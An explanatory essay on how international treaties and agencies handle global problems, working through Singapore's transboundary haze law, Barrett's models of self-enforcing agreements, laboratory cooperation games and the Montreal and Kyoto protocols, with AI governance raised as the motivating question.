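# Global problems and international institutions: how agencies and treaties work, where they fail, and whether an atomic-energy-style agency could govern AI

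## What makes a problem global, and what international institutions are

International institutions are the treaties, agencies and standing meetings through which governments handle matters that none of them can settle alone. Governments founded many of the best-known ones after the Second World War to keep the peace, standardise air travel, lend money and monitor nuclear material. Newer ones deal with climate science and money laundering, and since 2023 governments and companies have been arguing over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) needs one too. The underlying difficulty is that about two hundred governments each have authority over only their own territory, while many harms that start in one country affect others.

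### A law that stops at the border

Smoke is one example of a problem that crosses borders. From 4 September to 25 October 2026, haze from forest and peatland fires in Indonesia lay over Singapore. The air reached the unhealthy range on 33 days and the very unhealthy range on five, according to *Arrest powers, criminal trials in absence of accused among proposed changes*, from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. Much of the burning clears land for oil palm and pulpwood, and a strong El Niño had dried out the region.

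Singapore passed the Transboundary Haze Pollution Act in 2014, a year after smog pushed the national air-pollution index to 401, on a scale where anything above 100 is unhealthy. Under the Act, a company commits an offence if it causes or condones a fire, even one abroad, whose smoke keeps Singapore's air unhealthy for 24 hours or more. The fine was up to S$100,000 a day, with a maximum of S$2 million.

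The Act has a short record. The Straits Times' *Unhealthy air quality in S'pore sufficient to trigger haze pollution law* reports that in 2015 the National Environment Agency sent notices to six Indonesian companies telling them to put out their fires. It closed two of the cases after the firms said they had already given up the land. The other four were still open eleven years later, and no company had paid a fine. The environment minister, Grace Fu, told parliament that three of those four firms came up again in the 2026 episode, according to The Straits Times' *MPs raise questions on $20m fine, delay in strengthening haze law* (2026).

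The obstacles were mostly geographical. The burnt land, the company records and the witnesses were in Indonesia, and investigators in Singapore relied largely on what companies chose to send them, as The Straits Times' *Errant firms face $20m fine, blocked financial services under proposed changes* (2026) describes. In 2019 the agency's head wrote to the Indonesian government for information on the companies the agency suspected of burning land. The Straits Times' *Closer cooperation, resolve needed to fight haze* records that the minister at the time told parliament no answer had come. Even a conviction might have had no effect. Sean Tseng, an environmental lawyer, told The Straits Times that a fine works only if the company has assets or subsidiaries in Singapore, and often it has none.

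On 4 November 2026 parliament voted unanimously to toughen the Act. The maximum fine rose tenfold, to S$20 million. Officers may now arrest suspects who enter Singapore, and courts may try suspects in their absence. The agency can also order a suspect company to appoint private assessors to investigate its conduct. K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, explained that another country would quite likely refuse entry to Singapore's state investigators, while a private firm working for the company had a better chance of getting in. Fu said, "Our law enforcement powers do not extend into other countries' borders." Both remarks are in CNA's *Enhanced haze law 'not a silver bullet', international cooperation remains crucial*.

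Pressing harder strained relations with Indonesia. When the agency sent notices to ten companies in October, Indonesian ministers took offence at what they saw as legal over-reach, and one of them, Bahlil Lahadalia, warned that Jakarta might stop energy exports to countries that disrespected it. Two days later Indonesia cut its supply of natural gas to Singapore. Officially the gas was needed at home, and Bahlil denied any conflict, according to Lim, in *Transboundary Haze Tests Singapore-Indonesia Ties*. Few people seem to have thought the timing was a coincidence; Tanamal and Karyza (2026), in *Ministers up ante in RI-Singapore row*, treated the gas cut as part of a quarrel that began with the haze. Tensions eased when the two foreign ministers met in Jakarta on 27 October and agreed on a joint task force to share information and identify the companies responsible, as reported in The Business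 Times' *Singapore, Indonesia reach political commitment to address transboundary issues*. Singapore gained what influence it had over the source of the smoke once Indonesia's government agreed.

### Global public goods and free riding

Haze is a regional problem, and in one respect an easy one, because the smoke mostly blows one way and so few countries are involved that two foreign ministers can meet to discuss it. A problem is global when its effects reach every country, wherever they begin. Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet no matter where it is emitted, and air passengers carry new viruses between countries. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on international institutions that the company put together with outside experts, gives an AI example in which someone in one country misuses a system that a company built in a second and causes damage in a third.

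Economists describe the solution to such a problem as a global public good. *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, by the economist William Nordhaus in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out the two properties of a public good. One person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and keeping others from benefiting is impossible or very expensive. The textbook example, which Whiteside (2009) repeats in *Why Cooperate?*, is a lighthouse, which guides every passing ship, including those whose owners paid nothing towards it. A global public good benefits every country, whether or not that country helped pay for it. The eradication of smallpox is about as pure an example as exists, because no country can be excluded from a world without the disease.

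Nordhaus's list includes slowing greenhouse warming, protecting the ozone layer, discovering antibiotics and controlling nuclear weapons. Some of these fit the label "public good" better than others. The knowledge of how to make an antibiotic is a public good, but the pills are not, since a patent or a high price will keep them from people who need them. The label is most useful for drawing attention to how these things are paid for.

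When a country will get a shared benefit anyway, its government has a reason to let others bear the cost, which is called free riding. Climate policy encourages this because a government that cuts emissions spends its own citizens' money now, while the benefits are spread across the world and go mostly to people not yet born. Governments can free ride without acting in bad faith, since ministers answer to their own voters or party and their job is more or less to look after those people first. As Anomaly (2009) puts it in *Why Cooperate?*, leaders who each act on such incentives often leave all their countries worse off.

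The same temptation exists within a country, but there the government can force people to contribute. Few people would volunteer to pay for street lighting or an army, so the state taxes everybody and fines those who refuse. No higher authority can tax and fine states in the same way.

### Sovereignty and consent

The reason is sovereignty. Nordhaus (2015) traces the idea, as textbooks usually do, to the Treaty of Westphalia of 1648, and divides it into three principles: nations have a right to govern themselves, states are legally equal, and no state may interfere in another's internal affairs. The United Nations Charter of 1945 includes the same principles. Under Article 2, the organisation is based on the "sovereign equality of all its Members", and nothing in the Charter authorises it to intervene in essentially domestic matters, except through enforcement measures decided by the Security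 Council.

Sovereign states take on obligations mainly by agreeing to them, usually in a treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules for treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called, so a "protocol" or a "convention" can be one. Besides signature, many treaties require ratification, the formal act by which a state confirms that it consents to be bound. They take effect when the conditions in their text are met, which often takes years. For example, delegates adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980.

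Once in force, a treaty binds its parties, and a government may not plead its own domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. But it binds only its parties. Article 34 of the Convention is a single sentence, under which a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. The same logic runs through the smaller print. An amendment does not bind a party that declines it. A state may also attach a reservation when it joins, a statement that it will not accept certain provisions, within limits. (There is one side door. A treaty rule can harden into custom that binds outsiders too, though this depends on what states do over time and no one can simply order it.)

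Many treaties also let states leave by following an exit clause. If a treaty has no such clause, a party may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. If a party commits a serious breach, the others may suspend or end the treaty. This remedy is sensible for a trade deal but odd for a global public good, because countries that respond to a polluter by polluting more also hurt themselves.

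### What an international agency is

Governments often create an international agency, a standing body with its own staff and an agreed task, to do the work a treaty describes. Agencies are normally founded by treaty too, so they also begin with their members' consent and have only the powers those members wrote down.

Most formal agencies have a similar structure. The member states meet, often only once a year or less, to settle broad questions. A smaller governing board of members makes decisions between those meetings. At the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, this board is a council of 36 states. A secretariat, the permanent staff under a director or secretary-general, prepares the meetings, collects data and employs specialists. Agencies get most of their money from their members and cannot raise taxes if members pay late. At the United Nations,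 the General Assembly divides the bill among the members, and a state that falls two full years behind loses its vote there, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond its control.

In her chapter of the Microsoft collection, the political scientist Julia Morse counts 66 treaty-based international organisations in 1945 and 313 by the end of the Cold War. Since then growth has come chiefly from informal bodies, nearly 150 of them, which have no legal status and often few staff or none. Examples include the G7, a forum of seven large industrial democracies, and the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. Governments like informal bodies because they are quick to start and easy to change, and because governments give up less autonomy by joining them.

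### The General Assembly and the Security Council

People who hope for a world authority usually look to the United Nations. It has no true parliament or cabinet, though two of its bodies resemble them.

Each of the General Assembly's 193 members has one vote, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's. The Assembly may discuss nearly anything within the Charter's scope. It approves the organisation's budget, elects the Security Council's temporary members, and decides important questions by two-thirds of those voting. It can recommend action to governments on matters such as pollution or disarmament, but cannot pass laws that bind them. While the Security Council is dealing with a dispute, the Assembly may not make recommendations about it unless the Council asks.

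The Security Council can give orders that all members of the United Nations agree, in Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out. Morse traces this power to Franklin Roosevelt, who had watched the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, fail to prevent a war and wanted a successor that could enforce its decisions. Under Chapter VII, if the Council finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it may impose economic sanctions, cut transport and communications, and, if those fall short, use force. These measures are the exception to the rule on domestic affairs, so a state cannot object to them on the ground that the matter is internal.

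The Council's power is limited by who votes and who supplies the means. The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision needs nine votes, and on anything beyond procedure all five permanent members must concur. This gives each of them a veto, though the article on voting doesn't use the word. In practice, a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on ways of settling it peacefully, but not when it votes on measures under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself or an ally.

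The Council also has no soldiers of its own. Article 43 requires members to provide forces under special agreements, which governments were to negotiate "as soon as possible", but they have never concluded one. When the Council authorises force, it relies on willing states to send their own troops.

### The gap, and the jobs it leaves

A global problem spans the whole world, but national governments hold the authority to make law, the power to tax and the means of coercion. Nordhaus, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this the Westphalian dilemma. No majority of countries can legally force a reluctant one to help supply a global public good, and he calls the resulting need for unanimity "a recipe for inaction". This is a little too strong, because only an agreement meant to bind every country needs every country's consent. Thirty willing states can conclude a treaty among themselves,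 and Nordhaus himself mentions that the UN's register holds more than 200,000 treaties and related actions. His point holds best where a few countries that stay out can undo what the rest achieve.

Institutions work inside this gap, and the haze shows what they do. They first have to bring states in, above all Indonesia, without which a haze agreement would achieve very little. Then they have to establish where the fires are and whose smoke is whose. A meteorological centre that Singapore hosts for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) already does part of this by monitoring hotspots and issuing early warnings. Governments then need to write rules, for example on burning or the upkeep of peatland. They may also share technology and other help, though the help needed is not always what the giver has in mind. When Singapore and Malaysia offered assistance in October 2026, an Indonesian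 disaster official said firefighters on the ground could be more useful than helicopters. After that, inspectors need access to the land, and someone has to enforce the rules so that violators lose more by breaking them than by complying.

Others group these functions differently. Morse, following the political scientist Robert Keohane, names three: improving information, deterring rule-breaking and making cooperation easier. Microsoft lists four for international AI institutions: monitoring and managing the most serious risks, setting standards, building scientific consensus and widening access to resources. Neither list has a separate category for getting reluctant states to join. Microsoft's also has none for enforcement, which may reflect its interests as a company the rules would cover.

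Governments rarely give all six jobs to one body. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the science and leaves the rules to treaty negotiators. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and inspects what they do with it. If its inspectors find a violation, the agency can report the state to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

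## Why states leave shared problems unsolved

A permanent member's veto can protect a country that breaks a rule, but that matters only when some government would gain by breaking it. On some shared problems, such as agreeing on what time it is, no government would, and countries cooperate without inspectors or sanctions. Global emissions, by contrast, are higher than when climate negotiations began more than thirty years ago. The two problems differ, probably not in the skill of the diplomats, but in whose effort counts and in what a government gains by holding back.

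### Whose effort counts

In a 2007 talk at the Carnegie Council, the economist Scott Barrett used deflecting an asteroid, eradicating polio and slowing climate change as examples of global public goods that call for different efforts from different countries.

Slowing climate change depends on countries' total effort, so an emissions cut in one country can replace a cut in another. A few small countries can therefore stay out without ruining the result, but every government also has an incentive to free ride on the others' cuts.

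Eradicating polio, by contrast, depends on the country that does least, because as long as the virus circulates anywhere, travellers can carry it back to the rest of the world. No country can free ride, since the others can't make up for its inaction, and a country that can afford a vaccination campaign usually wants one. Eradication stalls where governments are too poor, too busy with other diseases or too caught up in a war to run a campaign. Other countries then have good reason to pay for the work, as they did with smallpox.

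A single country with a suitable rocket would be enough to deflect an asteroid. It would save itself along with everyone else, so the mission would be worth the cost even if no other country contributed. The risk is that several capable governments might delay, each waiting for another to pay. Other countries would also want a say in the plan, since a partly successful deflection could move the point of impact from one country to another.

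### Coordination and cooperation

Aviation rules are easier than any of these. If pilots and controllers everywhere else use the same radio procedures, a country that invents its own will scare off foreign airlines and endanger its own planes. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others are doing. Governments may disagree over which rule to adopt, and some may dislike the one chosen, but once a rule is in place no country gains by breaking it.

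Cutting emissions looks more like a prisoners' dilemma than a coordination game: each state does better by not cutting, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cut. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, warns against taking comfort from the many international problems that resemble coordination games. Players in a prisoners' dilemma can still cooperate if a third party enforces their agreement, as a court enforces a contract, but no third party can do that for states.

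Governments can sometimes escape the dilemma by giving the shared resource an owner. Iceland extended its fishing limit from four miles to 12 in 1958, 50 in 1972 and 200 in 1975. Other countries eventually accepted the claim, and Iceland could then keep foreign boats away and manage the fish better. This works for fish that stay near one coast, but not for the atmosphere, because no country can close off its share.

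### Why an agreement stops at four

No outside power will enforce a climate treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers keeping it to breaking it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, argued that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, gives a simpler version of the model that uses only school arithmetic.

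In a simple model, 20 identical countries each choose whether to act. Acting uses 1 unit of a country's resources and gives every country, itself included, a benefit worth 0.3 units. A country therefore loses 0.7 units by acting, however many others act. If all 20 act, each gains 20 × 0.3 − 1 = 5 units, for a world total of 100, compared with nothing if none act.

Suppose any country may sign a treaty. The members choose together whatever is best for them as a group, while outsiders choose alone and so hold back. With k members, each gets a net 0.3k − 1 if the group acts, so acting is worthwhile only if 0.3k is at least 1. Three members would each give up 1 to get 0.9, so they do nothing. Four would each get 1.2, a net gain of 0.2.

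The treaty also stops growing at four members. A fifth member would get 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, but as an outsider it gets 1.2 from the other four's efforts without acting itself. None of the original four would gain by leaving, because the remaining three would then stop acting and the country that left would drop from 0.2 to zero. The four members end up with 0.8 between them and the 16 outsiders with 19.2, for a total of 20, which is a fifth of the possible total.

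The 20 states could not hold a treaty together by threatening to tear it up if anyone leaves. If one left, the other 19 would still get 4.7 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping, so they would carry on, and the deserter knows it. Barrett counts only threats that the punishers would want to carry out, and the model's results depend mostly on this rule.

Changing the benefit while keeping the cost at 1 gives an uncomfortable pattern.

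| Benefit of one country's action to each country | Countries that act under the treaty | World's gain with the treaty | World's gain if all 20 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 17 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 22 | 220 |

Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can keep every country in only when the gains from cooperating are small. Gains here are the improvement over what countries would do without a treaty. When they are large, two of 20 countries are enough to make acting worthwhile for themselves, and the other 18 can leave it to them. Protecting the ozone layer is consistent with this conclusion. Barrett calculates that a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals was worth so much to each industrial country that it would have wanted one even if no other country followed.

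The number four depends on the costs and benefits assumed in the model. With other values, the largest stable agreement can have fewer than three countries or as many as 150. The model's pessimistic conclusion also rests on assumptions that are open to reasonable dispute. It treats countries as identical, but a very large country gains enough from its own cuts that it may make some of them alone. It leaves out trade restrictions against outsiders and payments to reluctant countries, the two remedies that negotiators have relied on most. It also assumes that each cut is worth as much as the last, with no dangerous threshold that the world must avoid crossing. Other economists have since found that stable agreements can be any size if the cost of each further cut rises at first and then levels off.

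Barrett generously assumes that every member keeps its promises. The treaty still stops growing at four members when each action is worth the same to members and outsiders, as it is here. A state that wants to free ride doesn't need to cheat, because it can lawfully stay out.

The early climate record is consistent with free riding. Barrett (2008) recounts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a 1988 conference in Toronto called for the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. By 2004 emissions had risen 32 per cent. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg had each promised to meet the target on their own, but none did. In 1992 the European Community offered to tax carbon and energy if the other rich countries did the same. They declined, and the Community dropped the tax. Free riding may not be the whole explanation, because domestic industries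 also lobby against such taxes.

### Games with real money

Laboratory games can test cooperation without the influence of lobbyists. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund without talking to the others. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, each player had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

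Most groups missed the target. This is hardly surprising at the two lower risks. If everyone in a group pays €2 every round, each player keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €20 when the risk is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. At 90 per cent the average falls to €4, so paying was plainly the better plan for the group, yet only five of the ten groups reached the target.

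Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, blames the rule against talking, which real negotiators don't face. Suppose the six could sign a treaty to pay €20 each, and one then pulled out. The other five would do best to pay €84 in total and leave the remaining €36 to the one that left. That player could pay and be left with €4, or refuse and expect €4 on average. Either is far worse than the €20 it would have kept by staying in, so the threat of disaster would enforce the treaty and the players would only have to coordinate.

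This holds only if everyone knows what triggers the disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for the common pool at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, representing the benefit of slowing gradual climate change. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding.

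The game had four versions, each played by ten groups. In the first, players knew both the threshold and the loss. In the second, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In the fourth, both were uncertain. A spinning wheel settled the unknown values after everyone had paid.

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the disaster, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made no real difference. In each of the two groups that failed, one player had broken a pledge. When the threshold was uncertain, the disaster was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 per cent likely in the other four, and a spin of the wheel brought it about in all four. The average pool was 150.9 chips when everything was known. It was 77.2 when only the threshold was unknown, which was below the lowest possible threshold.

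The arithmetic explains much of the difference. With a known threshold of 150, a player who expects the other nine to give 15 chips each can bring the total to 150 by spending €6, and so avoid losing €15. When the threshold may lie anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the player who gives the chip. The player also receives the usual €0.05, but the chip may cost €1. The whole group gains €2 from the same chip. Everyone would like the pool to reach 200, but nobody wants to pay for the next chip, so the players again face a prisoners' dilemma.

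Groups facing an unknown threshold proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than the other groups, but about four in five of their players then gave less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players gave at least what they had pledged.

The game isolates one cause of failure, uncertainty about the threshold, and the result has held up. But a few hours in a computer room with small sums at stake can't show how governments will behave over decades. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that groups still succeed when the uncertainty is small and fail once it passes a certain size. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than players with no threshold.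 For climate, the uncertainty is large. One well-known estimate puts the danger point for the great ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and more research may not narrow such ranges much.

### Repeated dealings, linked issues and smaller groups

The political scientist Robert Keohane is more hopeful because governments deal with each other repeatedly. A government that cheats may find its partners uncooperative later, and institutions help by keeping track of what each government did.

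Barrett's answer is to repeat the game. Suppose one of four cooperating countries cheats once, then makes amends by acting alone for a period while the other three do nothing. Each of the three gets 0.3 in that period, compared with 0.2 if they forgive the cheat at once and all four act, so they prefer to carry out the punishment. With five countries, each victim still gets 0.3 from punishing but would get 0.5 from forgiving. The four victims would rather forgive, and the cheat can expect this, so the limit is again four cooperating countries.

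Barrett treats a damaged reputation as a real penalty for breaking treaties, because a state known for breaking them will struggle to make new ones. But custom obliges states only to keep the treaties they join, not to join them in the first place. Keohane's argument about reputation is therefore strong on cheating by treaty members but weak on free riding by states that stay out. It is strongest among neighbours, because they are few and meet often, which may be why Singapore and Indonesia could patch up their quarrel over haze within weeks.

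Governments can also link an agreement that is hard to enforce to one that is easier to enforce, such as a trade agreement. If one country raises its tariffs, another can raise its own against that country alone, but nobody can withhold a stable climate from a single offender. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, had players vote on whether to link the two. Groups tried the link more often when one player's vote was enough to impose it, but they coordinated less well and did worse overall than when it took a majority.

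Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, doubted that efforts against climate change should depend entirely on one global treaty. She had studied fishers and farmers who manage shared resources by their own rules, and argued that cities, regions and groups of countries could start in the same way, building trust and gaining local benefits such as cleaner air. Barrett objects that such communities live under a state that can step in. The fishing cooperative at Alanya in Turkey, one of Ostrom's best-known cases, got its authority from national legislation.

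Even so, the four-country result holds only if there is a single treaty. If the 20 countries formed five separate groups of four, each group would gain by acting, no member could leave without stopping its own group from acting, and the world would get its full 100. This arrangement is fragile because the groups would have to stay separate and exactly the right size, but it suggests that a single grand agreement may be the wrong goal. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* reaches a similar result with a more general model, in which overlapping coalitions produce more cooperation than a single one.

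### The realist doubt

*The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) rejects, at least on questions of war and peace, the premise behind all these arguments that a well-designed institution can change what governments do. Realists such as John Mearsheimer explain world politics by the distribution of power. His argument starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state can hurt others, no state can be sure of another's intentions, all states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. He concludes that institutions reflect the calculations of the great powers and have "minimal influence on state behavior".

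Countries in Barrett's model care only about their own gains, but realists argue that a state that fears its neighbours also cares who gains more. Four countries that end up with 0.2 each while outsiders get 1.2 might then refuse even the small treaty, and a government that suspects a rival of racing ahead in AI may think its own restraint would give that rival an advantage.

Keohane and Martin (1995) replied that events were already going against Mearsheimer, who had suggested that NATO might fall apart without a Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably weaken. By 1995 the Community had become the European Union and was taking in new members, and NATO was preparing to do the same. Keohane and Martin also found it odd that Mearsheimer called institutions unimportant in an article that opens by describing how much faith major governments put in them. That faith is weaker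 evidence than the expansion, since governments can be wrong about what works. But a realist could answer that NATO planned to grow because its strongest member wanted it to.

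## How treaties bring states in and keep them

In the model treaty that stopped growing at four members, members got nothing that outsiders lacked, and there was no penalty for staying out. Negotiators can change both. They can restrict trade with outsiders, pay poorer members or share technology with them (the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty), and give some countries more time to comply. They can also choose how many states must ratify before the treaty takes effect, and how easily a member may leave. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer uses all of these devices, and every member of the United Nations belongs to it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change used fewer of them, and the United States never joined.

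### What governments agreed in Montreal

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists warned in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would damage it. By the mid-1980s the damage was far worse than they had forecast, with a huge hole opening over Antarctica in spring (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, 2020).

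The first terms, which governments signed in September 1987, were modest. Under the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), each party had to hold its use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from mid-1993 and to 50 per cent from mid-1998. The parties agreed only to freeze their use of three halons, gases used in fire extinguishers.

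Governments counted consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. CFC-11 had a weight of 1 and CFC-115 a weight of 0.6. A country that made 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-115, and exported 300 tonnes of the CFC-11, had a weighted consumption of 1,000 + (500 × 0.6) − 300 = 1,000 tonnes. To halve that figure, it could cut more of whichever gas was cheaper to give up, but replacing its own production with imports would not lower the figure.

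The Montreal Protocol could take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least 11 states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. A government could therefore ratify early without fear of having to cut its consumption alone. Enough governments ratified in time, including Britain, which did so sixteen days before the deadline.

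Other clauses of the Montreal Protocol closed off the usual ways of joining on easier terms. No party could attach a reservation, and latecomers had to meet at once whatever limits already applied to the founders. But developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could wait ten years longer than the rest, provided they stayed below that figure. The parties could also tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote, if the majority accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The result bound even those who had voted against it, which is rare among sovereign states. By 1992 the parties had agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996, with small exceptions, whereas the 1987 text had required them to cut it by half.

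### Trade with outsiders

Article 4 restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Within a year of the Protocol taking effect, every party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. A ban on importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, was to follow. From 1993, developing-country members could no longer export the chemicals to non-parties, and a rich member that did so had to count the shipment against its own consumption limit.

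Adding a ban on trade with outsiders changes the result in the earlier example of 20 countries. Joining still costs a member 1 and gives every country 0.3, but each member's ban now also costs every outsider 0.1. With six members, an outsider gets 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 if it stays out and 2.1 − 1 = 1.1 if it joins, so it stays out. With eight members, it gets 1.6 outside and 1.7 inside, so it joins, and the advantage of joining grows with each new member until all 20 are in. A clause that suspends every obligation until eight countries have ratified solves the problem of reaching eight, because the first countries to ratify bear no cost while they wait for the others.

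This calculation omits the ban's cost to the members themselves. Here the threat was credible because a ban on foreign CFCs protected the members' own manufacturers. Article 4 also exempted any non-member that met the same limits and reported the same data, which made the ban harder to attack as plain protectionism.

Later amendments added new chemicals, and the trade rule also covers states that decline those amendments. Under the amended treaty text from the United Nations Environment Programme's Ozone Secretariat, a state that has not accepted the controls on a substance counts as a non-party for that substance.

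### Paying poorer countries

Trade limits work best on countries that depend on trade in the goods concerned. China and India could make CFCs for their own large markets, and both stayed out at first. The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol committed richer parties to "facilitate" aid and credit for substitutes but set no amount. In London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the agreed extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its committee. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Both governments had asked for money before joining, though they may have had other motives too.

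The payments have to continue as the treaty grows. In November 2026 the parties met in Kigali to refill the Fund for 2027–2029. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's expert panel had put the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, but the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million is new and the rest is left over from earlier years. The total is little more than half of the panel's lowest figure, and down from $965 million for the previous three years.

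### The Kigali Amendment and the state of the ozone layer

Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs to the Protocol and set a global cut of about 80 per cent by 2047. A treaty that 198 parties had joined to protect the ozone layer now also addresses a climate problem, and 176 of them have ratified the amendment. A ban on trade in HFCs with countries outside the amendment begins in 2033.

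The review *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* estimates that HFCs would add 0.28 to 0.44 °C of warming by 2100 without the Kigali Amendment and about 0.04 °C with it. The avoided warming is slightly less than the "up to half a degree" that campaigners often cite.

The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The ozone layer responds more slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The Antarctic hole of 2025 was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). One mild year is weak evidence because polar weather strongly affects the hole,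 but it is consistent with a slow recovery.

There have been breaches. After 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell more slowly than it should have, partly because of new emissions from eastern China that probably came from new production. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, also don't match what governments report.

To estimate what the Montreal Protocol achieved, researchers model a world without it. Young and colleagues, whose work is described in *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate*, estimated that damaging ultraviolet radiation would have risen by about 400 per cent over this century. Plants would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by 2100, enough to add 0.5 to 1.0 °C of warming. Estimates like this depend on how fast emissions would otherwise have grown. *Quantifying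 the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* notes that the earlier models assumed continued strong growth, in one case 3 per cent a year until 2065. Governments would probably not have let the ozone layer collapse for 75 years without acting, so the models probably credit the treaty with some cuts that countries would have made anyway.

### Was the ozone problem just easy?

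A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. Substitutes were cheaper than industry had predicted, and the big producers expected to sell them. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 without a treaty. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, examined cuts in CFC emissions during the late 1980s, before the Protocol's limits took effect, and found a pattern that looked like countries acting in their own interest. They suggested that the Protocol was more a symbol than a case of real cooperation. Barrett's calculation that each industrial country would have wanted a ban even if it acted alone supports this view.

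This explains why rich countries moved early, but it explains what came later less well. In 1987 industry had no ready replacement for many uses, and firms had little reason to develop one until governments guaranteed that the old chemicals would go. The treaty was therefore part of the reason that replacing them was cheap. Rich countries' self-interest also doesn't explain why India and China joined. Their CFC use was set to grow with incomes, and skin cancer in fair-skinned populations was not a pressing worry there. Both joined after the Fund existed. The trade ban and the money probably had most of their effect on the second hundred members, while the first few dozen might have acted under a much weaker treaty.

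Neither condition holds for carbon dioxide. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and thousands of companies in most countries produce or burn them.

### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrial countries, which together were to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. A few months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate had resolved by 95 votes to none that the country should not sign a treaty limiting its emissions unless the treaty also committed developing countries to limit theirs. President Clinton's administration signed anyway but never asked the Senate to ratify, and President Bush rejected the Protocol in 2001.

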